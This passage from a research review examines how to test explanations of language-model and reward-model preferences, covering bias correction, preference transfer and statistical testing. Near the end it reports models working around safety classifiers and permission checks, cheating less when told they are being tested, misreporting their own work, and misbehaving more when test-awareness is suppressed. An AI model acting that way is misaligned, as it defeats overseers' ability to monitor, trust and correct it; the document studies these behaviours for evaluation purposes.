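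The early hypotheses, such as theoretical rigor, tended to be ones that o3-mini also gave without data. Later hypotheses, about storytelling and how a paper connects to other research, were less common without data but explained more of the pairs. An explainer asked only once might therefore return mostly guesses it would have made without seeing the data. This could also be why an explainer named a planted preference when the reward model's scores were mostly noise.

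Human reviewers seem to share these assumptions. Their comments tended to address the aspects that o3-mini named most often without data (a correlation of 0.49), but the correlation between how often they addressed an aspect and how well it explained the scores was slightly negative (−0.14). Like the shoppers, reviewers may give reasons that sound appropriate for the choice and omit others that affect it.

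The study provides better evidence about o3-mini's assumptions than about what reviewers reward. Its 20 hypotheses together explained 97 percent of the pairs, but even five hypotheses that each fit a random half of the pairs would cover the same share. A language model judged whether each hypothesis fit, usually from GPT-4o's summaries, and it was less confident about rigor than about storytelling. Rigor may be harder to judge from a summary, although judgments based on full papers were mostly consistent with those based on summaries.

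### Looking only for confirmation

An explainer that can run its own tests should be able to correct a bad first guess, but only if it chooses tests that could prove the guess wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game from Wason's 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, then proposes other sets of three and learns whether each set fits.

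Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6, and the player guesses that the rule is even numbers increasing by two. Proposing 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, but it would also get a yes if the rule were any increasing numbers. Proposing 1, 2, 3 is more useful because it breaks the guessed rule, so a yes shows that the guess is wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven setups, including three Qwen models that each ran with and without reasoning. All eleven mostly proposed numbers that fit their current guess at the rule. Gemini-2.5-Pro made about two proposals that didn't fit its guess for every three that did, and found the rule 73 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B with reasoning made one such proposal for every seven that fit, and found the rule 41 percent of the time.

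Two prompts originally developed for people raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent in the six setups with reasoning. One asks for an example that is opposite to the last one in some way, and the other asks the player to track both the rule and its complement. Without reasoning, the second prompt often made performance worse.

Testing an example that fits the guess is sometimes the right way to disprove it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" but the real rule is "increasing even numbers", proposing 1, 2, 3 fits the guess and gets a no, which shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues note this problem but used mostly broad rules, for which tests that break the guess are more useful. Confirmation bias also isn't the only reason for failure, since turning on reasoning made Qwen3-32B more successful even though it proposed fewer numbers that broke its guess.

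The game involves numbers rather than preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about explainers. But an explainer could make the same mistake. To check whether a reward model favors bold text, it might only test adding bold text. If the score rose, the explainer would miss that italics or headings have the same effect.

### Hypotheses that experts liked

Experts can't reliably identify the useful hypotheses by reading them. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a Qwen model's behavior changed as it trained to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate and often betray one another. They generated hypotheses in three ways:

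- Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized the games, and Claude Opus 4.5 read the summaries and proposed how behavior had changed.
- A sparse autoencoder found features of the transcripts that became more or less common during training, and a language model described each feature.
- A language model combined related features into broader hypotheses.

Three people who had worked on the training setup rated whether each hypothesis was helpful and clear enough to apply to new examples. The researchers then gave three LLM predictors two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. A hypothesis passed if it made the predictors significantly more accurate.

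| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Passed the prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 21% (3 of 14) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 45% (9 of 20) |
| Combined features | 85% | 83% | 90% (26 of 29) |

The hypotheses from summaries received the highest ratings but helped prediction least often. One hypothesis was that the model increasingly proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players. That would be an important discovery, but the increase in prediction accuracy was too uncertain to count.

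The test probably exaggerates the difference between the methods. Each excerpt was 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Checking a hypothesis about secret betrayal may require reading much more of the game, while a single sentence can be enough to check one about the model calling itself an emperor. The researchers also took one excerpt from where the behavior appeared and the other at random, which favors behavior that is easy to spot.

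A second study tested whether the hypotheses helped people, using 277 responses from 32 participants. Of the six hypotheses from summaries, only one (an increasing focus on opposing Germany) raised accuracy, and the other five lowered it. Of the twelve from combined features, seven raised accuracy and five lowered it. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the individual results are imprecise.

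An explanation that helps a language model predict behavior can mislead a person. The hypothesis that the model increasingly switched to foreign languages raised the LLM predictors' accuracy by 34 percentage points but lowered people's by 28. Several of the pairs people saw contained no foreign language, so people may have looked for a clue that wasn't there.

### Four errors and how to expose them

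A convincing explanation may name something unrelated to the choice. In the experiment with the novel, the description of the crib seemed to increase the emotional impact but had no effect on it. For a reward model, held-out pairs can expose this error, because the attribute won't predict which response the model prefers.

Testing an explanation on held-out pairs can't show whether an attribute causes a preference or merely accompanies the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found the accent irritating and said this had made them like the teacher less. Knowing that a student disliked the accent would help predict that the student disliked the teacher. But the researchers had changed the teacher's manner and kept the accent essentially the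 same, so the accent couldn't explain the difference between the two groups. The equivalent test for a reward model is to edit one attribute of a response and keep the rest unchanged.

An explanation can also identify a real cause but describe it too narrowly or too broadly. The hypothesis that a reward model favors invented quotations was too narrow, because the model favored invented details in general. Testing more quotations would only have confirmed the hypothesis. To find this error, researchers have to test cases just outside the description, such as invented dates. The explanation "favors lists" is too broad if the model prefers lists only in how-to guides. To find that error, researchers have to test cases that fit the description but differ from the original examples, such as lists in answers to other kinds of questions.

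Finally, an explanation may be too vague to be proven wrong. Yan and colleagues give "Agent shows complex reasoning patterns" as an example of a hypothesis that is hard to apply. One test is whether independent judges who don't know the outcome make the same prediction from the explanation. In their study, agreement among the three LLM predictors rose from 0.04 without a hypothesis to 0.61 with one, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their hypotheses were therefore mostly specific enough for all three predictors to choose the same excerpt, though predictors can agree on a wrong answer.

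Another test is to reverse the labels, so that the losing response appears to have won, and ask a judge whether the explanation still fits. If it fits equally well, it can't explain why the winner won. "Specific and accurate information" would probably fail this test, since the person who said it about the Lucifer answer they hadn't chosen could have said the same about the one they had.

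## Do the discovered preferences carry over to other settings and to training?

Held-out data usually contain the same kind of question that the explanation was based on, so an explanation can predict the target model's answers to them and still fail to predict what the model does in a different task. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities that predicted models' held-out choices with 94 percent accuracy, then found that the same utilities made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote. Similarly, a language model trained with a reward model may or may not acquire the reward model's preferences.

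### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

If a model really favors an outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models and four kinds of outcomes. Three involved saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth was policy proposals.

They told each model that it was entering a competition to write a persuasive essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for one from the bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

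Across 8,400 such pairs, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

The same setup could detect other influences on quality:

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
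| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. The harmful outcomes included research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Models sometimes refused to write entries for these outcomes, and the entries they did write tended to be worse.

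Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferred outcomes were just not attractive enough. If so, the win rate should have risen with the gap between the two utilities, but it didn't. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

### What a defender of the utilities could answer

The utilities predict well which outcomes a model chooses. But a model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still put the same effort into every task, because its training rewarded good work whatever the consequences. On this view, the utilities would matter when the model chooses between outcomes, for instance when it allocates resources, but not when it writes an essay. That seems a fair defense of the utilities, though it implies that they are a poor guide to most of what a model does.

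A defender could also point to the results for harmful outcomes, which show that models sometimes respond to what their work will fund. But this is weak evidence for the utilities, because the researchers picked those outcomes themselves instead of taking them from the models' rankings. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, mentions one exception to the main result. When the gap in utility was largest, entries for the preferred outcome won significantly more often. All of this effect came from policy proposals, apparently because models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low. Strong aversions may therefore carry over even if ordinary preferences don't.

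One commenter on the post suspected the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did have an effect, and that the models' reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. This doesn't fully settle the question, because a mention of bioweapons might affect a model's writing even if the model doesn't believe the story. Another commenter asked how people would behave in the same situation. Nobody has tested this, and people might not write noticeably better essays for a charity they prefer either.

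The mismatch between the two measurements could also be the cause. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that personality questionnaires often fail to predict how models behave because they measure broad traits, which predict specific behavior only weakly even in people. Asking people about their intentions toward the specific behavior predicts it better. By the same reasoning, choices between pandas and policies may be the wrong way to predict essay quality.

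### Advice, refusals and test scores

Some behavior follows from a model's stated preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five unnamed leading models. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs, and separately ranked 36 of them in a single response. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

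The researchers then looked for signs of these preferences in new conversations, without telling the models to act on them.

| Behavior in the new conversations | Relationship with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients, correlation of 0.57 to 0.83 |
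| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relationship in two |
| Completing longer tasks with tools to win money for a recipient | No detectable relationship |

The high correlations for advice are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because asking which recipient a user should support is almost the same as asking which one the model prefers. The prompt for pairs also described the decision as subjective, which may have made models more likely to use their own preferences.

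The refusals are more informative because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. But the reasons the models gave for refusing could be misleading. On the reading questions, some said that answering would be cheating, although their pattern of refusals suggested that they disliked the recipient.

Where the preferences did affect accuracy, the effect was tiny. One model answered 88.9 percent of reading questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 percent for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The tests with longer tasks covered only ten recipients for each model, so they could have missed an effect of this size. *Value Leakage* (2026) did find that how long models persisted at a task of this kind depended on who would receive the donation.

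Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why preferences might affect advice but hardly affect performance. Training models to be helpful may suppress the preferences whenever a user needs a task done well. If so, the preferences could reappear in situations that this training didn't cover. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce a consistent ranking but affect little else. The experiments can't show which explanation is correct.

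Preferences can also change when a model has to deal with someone else's decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compared models' answers to standard one-shot questions about sharing with their choices in strategic games. In the one-shot questions, every model put a lot of weight on environmental outcomes, and the models also seemed to value their partner's payoff. The weights inferred from the games were lower, and much lower for the environment. Predictions based on the questions alone would have overestimated how generously the models played.

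### Inferring preferences from medical decisions

A decision under uncertainty depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate the two. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked each model to diagnose a disease, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had the disease. They then looked for the costs that would best account for the decisions, given those probabilities:

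expected cost of diagnosing the disease = chance the patient is healthy × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of ruling it out = chance the patient is ill × cost of a missed disease

Two models that assign a patient the same probability of disease can still make different decisions if they penalize errors differently. Suppose a model puts the chance of disease at 10 percent, and its penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and a fixed 0.5 for deferring. The expected penalties are 0.9 for diagnosing the disease, 0.4 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should rule the disease out. If the penalty for a missed disease were 10 instead of 4, ruling it out would have an expected penalty of 1.0, and the model should defer.

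Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched what each set of costs implied.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The models described their own priorities poorly. Their answers typically gave missed diseases more weight, relative to false alarms, than their decisions did. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help.

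However, the inferred costs were chosen to fit the same decisions they are scored on, which gives them an unfair advantage. Some models also deferred nearly every time in some of the medical domains, and it's easy to find costs that fit a model that always makes the same decision.

A stronger test is whether the inferred costs predict how a model will respond to a new instruction. The researchers told the models to use particular costs and predicted how much their decisions would improve, measured by those costs, if they fully complied. The predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. When the researchers instead used costs inferred from the decisions made after the instruction, the correlation rose to 0.91. This suggests that the original predictions missed mostly because the models only partly adopted the costs they were given, although the second figure isn't a forecast,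 since it uses the behavior it is meant to explain.

The approach failed to predict how much models would improve when given the correct probability of disease for each patient. Predicted and actual improvements correlated at −0.26. The predictions kept each model's old costs and assumed that only its beliefs would change, but supplying the probability also changed the inferred costs, and models became less willing to defer. Even repeating a model's own earlier estimate back to it had this effect. A preference inferred under one prompt may therefore not hold under another, even when the new prompt seems to add only a fact.

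### How much the wording matters

Small changes in wording can also strengthen, weaken or reverse a preference. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of baby names, fictional cities and numbers, where neither option is better. They had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. Each model compared 200 pairs of each kind of item, in both orders and with all 50 wordings, which made 20,000 comparisons per kind.

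They then tested 29 features that might influence the choices. Some preferences were strong and shared by every model. Averaged over all the wordings, the models picked the larger of two numbers 70 to 79 percent of the time and the name more popular for babies in 2020 65 to 75 percent. The models also tended to prefer names that start with a vowel. But Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first in the prompt 82 percent of the time, while GPT-5 Mini did so only 51 percent of the time.

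These averages hide large differences between wordings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the preference varied more from wording to wording than chance would explain in all 21 combinations of a feature and a kind of item examined. Preferences between numbers varied the most.

Some of the variation makes sense. When asked which option it "would put first", the model overwhelmingly chose the name that comes first in the alphabet, apparently because it treated the question as a request to sort the names. But a request to "identify your preferred option" also gave unusual results, and Blumer and colleagues found no clear reason. A wording that favored the first option listed for names tended to do the same for cities, so at least part of the effect comes from the wording itself.

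Someone who had used only one of the 50 questions could have reported a preference for alphabetical order that hardly exists under the others. The finding would even have passed a test on held-out pairs that used the same question. However, nothing is at stake in these choices, and wording may matter less when one option is clearly better.

### Why a bias may not reach the trained model

Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces between words sounds alarming, but whether a model trained with it would start using them depends on more than the reward model. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, the ideal result of training, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, is:

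probability of a response after training ∝ probability before training × e^(score/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. A response therefore becomes likely only if the original model had some tendency to write it, or if its score is high enough to make up for a weak tendency.

Suppose an attribute adds 2 points to a response's score and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the attribute by e^4, or about 55. If half of the original model's responses have bold text, the odds go from 1:1 to 55:1, and about 98 percent of responses will have it. If one response in a million has triple spaces, users would still see them in only about 55 responses in a million after training.

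A weaker penalty would in theory let even a very rare attribute dominate the model's responses, but training scores only the responses the model writes. It can't reinforce triple spaces if they never appear, and Wang and colleagues found none in the responses they sampled. The danger is greater for attributes that models already produce sometimes, such as confident claims or invented details.

The formula also shows that training depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, not only on which responses it prefers. Doubling every score leaves the order of the responses unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different trained models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, produced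 the weakest trained model.

### Correcting votes against refusals

The most practical test of an explanation is to act on it and see whether the result improves. Movva et al. did this with the LMArena votes, in which voters strongly disfavored refusals, even of harmful requests. In about 16 percent of the pairs, one response refused and the other didn't. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to favor complying with harmful requests over refusing them.

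They used the refusal feature to find harmful examples in which voters had rejected the refusal, then reversed those labels and trained a reward model on the corrected data. This improved safety by 37 percent on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, with no loss in overall performance.

The result shows that the explanation was good enough to find the votes that were doing harm, but not that refusals caused people to vote against a response, because reversing the votes would change the reward model either way. The cause may not matter for finding harmful votes. Movva et al. point out that a model can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies people's choices. For example, voters who disliked unrequested advice about sustainability could teach a reward model to penalize sustainability in general.

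The test that showed the gain is also close to what the correction changed, and it covered only the reward model. A chat model trained with that reward model might become safer by a different amount, or might start refusing harmless requests.

### Retraining reward models on their biases

He and colleagues used their explainer to find and correct biases in reward models. From 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six ways in which a response might score higher without being better:

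- repeating the same content at greater length
- using more formal or technical language
- restating details that the user had already given
- mentioning related topics that the user hadn't asked about
- sounding more certain than the content justifies
- adding precise margins of uncertainty to seem more credible

To retrain a reward model, the researchers took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, and had GPT-4o add one of these features to the other. They kept a pair only if the response people had preferred was still better. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to pick the better response even when the worse one has the attractive feature.

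Extra training of any kind might help, so they also retrained each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows scores on two benchmarks that test whether reward models resist superficial features.

| Reward model and benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | Data targeting the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
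| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted data did better in every row, but on RewardHackBench ordinary data accounted for more than half of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B came from targeting the biases. Skywork, which started with the highest scores, barely benefited. General ability, measured on JudgeBench, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork.

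These gains are evidence that the explanations described real weaknesses, since more ordinary data didn't fix them as effectively. But He and colleagues also tested only the reward models. They didn't use the corrected versions to train a chat model, which can expose problems with a correction that don't show up on a benchmark.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this with a correction for length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to write responses that a Skywork reward model scores highly, and subtracted a penalty for each token:

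adjusted score = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 8, for example, an extra 100 tokens cost a response 8 points. They trained four models at each of three values of λ. These are the average results without the penalty and with the strongest one:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
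| How well its confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty hadn't changed its confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and there was no clear change in flattery.

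The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models tend to prefer confident answers anyway. Once length is penalized, the model can easily score higher by dropping the doubts. This account fits the rise in confidence, but it doesn't establish why accuracy fell. Shorter answers might also contain more mistakes because the model has less room to work through the question.

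A developer who checked only length would have concluded that the correction had worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that more measurements of the same kind can't solve this problem. Even if researchers know the true quality of every response, no score based on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved to another attribute. This is because the outcome also depends on the model being trained, and the fixed set contains no information about what that model will write.

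They found a real example by re-examining a published correction for length. Across all prompts together, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four leading reward models favored shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The comparison within a prompt matters when a reward model is used to pick the best of several answers.

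They found that none of 30 published studies of such corrections reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their responses, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results. This test can still miss a shift to an attribute that nobody measured.

### Biases that resist a simple correction

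A correct description of a bias may not make the bias easy to remove. Fein and colleagues tried the same correction on several biases in five reward models. For length, they collected the reward model's activations on long and short correct answers to math problems, and took the difference between the two averages to get a direction that roughly represents length. They then removed the part of every activation that lay along this direction before the reward model computed its score.

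The correction reduced the biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. Before that, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". The correction reduced this drop without significantly lowering the models' accuracy on RewardBench 2.

The direction of the length bias depended on the reward model. An older model favored long answers, but several newer ones preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. The explanation that reward models favor long answers, though reasonable for the older model, would have been wrong for these newer ones.

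The correction didn't work well for flattery or for a tendency to score responses by how closely they resemble the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suspect that these biases depend on context and are mixed up with real signs of quality, so no single direction captures them. For example, whether agreeing with a user is flattery or good advice depends on whether the user is right.

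Retraining on targeted examples hasn't solved the problem of flattery either. In He and colleagues' experiment, it raised the score for resisting flattery by 3.8 points for FsfairX and 1.0 for RM-Mistral-7B but lowered it by 2.4 for Skywork. Retraining on ordinary preference data lowered the score for all three.

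## What should an explanation show before anyone relies on it?

No single test catches every way an explanation can be wrong. An explanation that predicts held-out choices may still be wrong about the cause, and one that passes an editing test may hold only for some kinds of prompt. How much testing an explanation needs depends on what someone plans to do with it.

### A testing procedure

1. Write the prediction down before the test, along with the size of effect that would count as a success. Otherwise it is easy to treat any result as support. Wang and colleagues wrote their hypothesis that Skywork-V2-8B favors invented details of any kind before they saw the results on the test prompts.
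2. Use held-out data. A hypothesis may fit the examples that suggested it only by luck.
3. Compare the predictor with one that has no explanation, because a high score can come from what the predictor already knew. In the CHIVE experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUC of 0.81 just by reading the conversation.
4. Include false hypotheses that sound plausible. If a method accepts those too, its approval means little. The search that found the preference for triple spaces had started from the idea that the reward model favors spelling errors, then tried repeated words. Adding these lowered the score by 0.40 and 0.76 points on average, while extra spacing raised it by 0.91.
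5. Edit in both directions, adding the attribute where it is absent and removing it where it is present. This exposes attributes that merely accompany the real cause, and rewriters that improve every text they touch. If an edit changes two things, test them separately as well. Renaming only max in the randomNum function cut Gemma's error rate from 87 to about 17 percent, and renaming only min cut it to about 7 percent. The error therefore depends mostly on the two names appearing together.
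6. Correct for the number of hypotheses tried, including those that failed. The best of many false hypotheses can look convincing.
7. Run the unedited prompt repeatedly to measure the target model's randomness. Otherwise an edit may get credit for a change that would have happened anyway. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so there the variation comes from the rewriter and the choice of prompts.
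8. Try other kinds of prompt, and other ways of making the same edit, to catch claims that are too broad or depend on exact wording. When Karvonen and colleagues had an agent redo each edit from a short description, about one result in ten did not recur.
9. Plant known biases and check whether the method finds them. The other steps test hypotheses that somebody has already proposed, so they can't reveal a preference that the method overlooked.

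Even one well-chosen edit to a prompt can show that a sensible explanation is wrong. In a case from Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning was that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The model's explanation left out the effect of position, as did those of the shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings.

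### Twenty hypotheses with 30 responses each

Suppose a researcher tests twenty hypotheses, each about a different behavior, and collects 30 responses before each edit and 30 after it. One edit reduces the behavior from 26 responses to 1, as in the randomNum case. Another reduces it from 18 to 13. The uncertainty in each change depends on the two rates, p₁ and p₂, and the number of responses per batch, n:

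standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the second edit, the rates are 0.60 and 0.43, so the standard error is √(0.0080 + 0.0082) ≈ 0.127, or 12.7 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 25 points. The interval around the 17-point drop therefore runs from a drop of 42 points to a rise of 8.

Twenty tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive if every hypothesis is false. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 20, to 0.25 percent, which widens the confidence interval to 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

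The simple formula is unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. For the first edit, it would put the upper end of the corrected interval above 100 points. The table uses Wilson's score method, which is more accurate. The p-values in the table come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if the responses with the behavior fell into the two batches at random.

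| | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the behavior | 26 of 30, then 1 of 30 | 18 of 30, then 13 of 30 |
| Drop | 83 points | 17 points |
| 95% interval, one test | 62 to 92 points | −8 to 39 points |
| Interval corrected for 20 tests | 47 to 94 points | −20 to 48 points |
| p-value, one test | about 2 in 100 billion | 0.30 |
| p-value corrected for 20 tests | about 4 in 10 billion | 1 |

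The first result is clear with or without the correction, but the second was not good evidence even without it. If all twenty hypotheses were false and each behavior occurred about half the time, about five of the twenty edits would still change the count by five or more responses.

The second hypothesis might still be right, because 30 responses are too few to detect a change of this size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop from 60 to 43 percent, the researcher would need about 140 responses per batch if this were the only test, or about 260 if it were one of twenty.

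### How much evidence each use needs

Someone debugging a model can work from a guess, because a wrong one wastes only a few small experiments. Even a method that is right one time in ten could be worth using if its hypotheses are specific enough to test.

An audit needs more, because its readers will act on the finding without repeating the work. If an auditor claims that a reward model favors invented details, the claim should have passed the first eight steps. The auditor should also report the size of the effect, the kinds of prompt it covers and the number of hypotheses tried. If the auditor reports finding no serious bias, the ninth step matters most, because a method that rarely finds planted biases would often find no serious bias even in a badly flawed model.

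A decision to release a model usually depends on a claim about what the model won't do across millions of future conversations. An explanation can help support that claim, but it isn't enough by itself, for two reasons.

### Rare cases

The first problem is that dangerous behavior may be too rare to affect average accuracy. Suppose an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent over 10,000 cases, five of which involve a dangerous action. Even if the explanation misled the predictor about all five, that would lower its accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

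Testing for the dangerous behavior directly gives a limit on how common it is. If n randomly chosen tests contain no failures, then with 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the limit would apply only to conversations like those tested.

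Developers do find problems this rare. A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or permission checks during internal use. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions Anthropic monitored. At that rate, the 7,000 pairs of questions that Mayne and colleagues used to test self-explanations would contain fewer than one such case on average.

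### Models with a reason to mislead

The second problem is that most tests of explanations give the model no reason to mislead anyone. For example, a model that predicts heart disease gains nothing by misreporting which symptoms it considered. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model that is trying to hide its reasoning. Such a model might give accurate explanations on ordinary questions and false ones only where it has something to hide. Its record on ordinary questions would then make the false explanations more convincing.

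A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of this, and newer models may react more strongly. The forum user peralice gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of attempts. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work is very tentative by peralice's own account, and this comparison covers only one task. But if the result holds more widely, predictions based on tests the model recognizes will underestimate how often it cheats elsewhere.

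The same post describes how Fable 5.2's explanations nearly misled peralice. An automated grader had flagged some of the model's attempts as cheating, and after skimming the explanations, peralice thought the grader was wrong. In fact, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. That claim could be checked against the code, but there is no similar record for checking a model's account of its motives.

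### Why not just run the edit?

Thirty new responses are better evidence of what one edit would do to one prompt than any explanation is. Anyone with access to the model can make the edit and collect them, so an explanation that predicts the edit's effect may seem pointless.

But someone first has to choose which edit to try. A thousand-word prompt allows far more edits than anyone could test, and the one that matters can be hard to guess. In one CHIVE case, a user asked for a script for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma wrote an elaborate story about the actor's secret donations to charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story, apparently because Gemma had read the headline as describing a gift to particular people. An explanation that pointed to this word would have saved a lot of searching.

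Explanations can also summarize many results. For example, "favors invented details" condenses the results of hundreds of edits into three words and, unlike a list of those results, gives a developer some idea of what to expect from untested prompts. The summary may be too broad, but the developer can find that out by testing it on new prompts.

Finally, some situations can't be staged. Nobody can give a model real control of dangerous equipment to see what it does, and a convincing imitation may still look like a test. People affected by a model's decisions may also have no access to the model, or the developer may have withdrawn it.

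### Did the model act differently because it suspected a test?

The hardest case is when a model behaves well because it suspects a test but doesn't mention the suspicion in its answer or its reasoning. Researchers can make the scenario more realistic, but this also changes other things about the prompt, so a change in behavior wouldn't show that the suspicion was responsible.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports three ways of measuring this awareness. The first is to compare the model's activations with directions that represent testing or monitoring. One such direction is the difference between the activations for a description of an AI undergoing testing and the activations for a description of an AI having a conversation. The second is to count how often a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mention a test. The third is to ask the model afterward how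 likely it is that the conversation was a test.

All three measures gave higher values for more suspicious scenarios and could distinguish tests from real use, but they correlated only weakly with one another. For tests built from real coding sessions, the first measure showed about as much awareness as in real use, while the other two showed much more. Anthropic says that awareness may have several aspects, or that the measurements may be "noisy or flawed".

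To find out whether the awareness affects behavior, Anthropic weakened three of these directions in the model's activations while it worked through 200 scenarios. Weakening the direction that represents behaving differently when observed made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

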